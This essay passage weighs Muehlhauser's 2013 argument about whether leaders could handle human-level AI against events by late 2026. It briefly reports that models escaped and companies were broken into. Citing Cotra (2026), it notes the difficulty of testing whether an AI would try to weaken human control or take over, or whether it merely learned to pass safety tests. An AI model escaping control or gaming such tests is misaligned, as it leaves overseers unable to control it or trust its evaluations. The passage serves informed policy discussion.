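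In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked whether the world's leaders could be trusted to manage the arrival of human-level AI without special efforts by people worried about it. He set out a hopeful argument that he did not accept himself, and credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman. According to this argument, there would probably be visible signs that human-level AI was coming, because progress in most fields is smooth. Leaders act on visible dangers, as they have by tracking asteroids and spending heavily on climate change, and avoiding an AI disaster would be more in their own interest than slowing climate change. They could find good advice by simple means, such as asking Nobel Prize winners. Researchers would probably understand why their AI systems worked, and early systems could help to make later ones safe.

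Muehlhauser still thought that whatever leaders did would probably not be enough. They had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, and they often failed to act despite plenty of warning. Many of the people who had believed AI was near had not taken safety very seriously. He also put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10 percent.

By late 2026, he had proved too pessimistic about some of this. Models escaped, companies were broken into, and developers responded to these warnings. Bilge reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks while it improved its security, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in August. Anthropic said it had slowed down too. The hope that researchers would understand their systems has fared much worse, because developers train these models instead of writing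 them line by line, and can't yet read a model's goals from its billions of numbers. Self-interest can also discourage caution as well as encourage it, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Even leaders who want to respond have to judge how much is enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether a more capable AI would try to weaken people's control over it or take over completely. Companies publish the results of their own tests, but it is hard to tell whether a model with a good score is safe or only learned in training to pass. Someone deciding whether a two-week pause in training was long enough has much less to go on than an aviation regulator deciding whether a plane should fly again, who can examine the wreckage and the repaired part.
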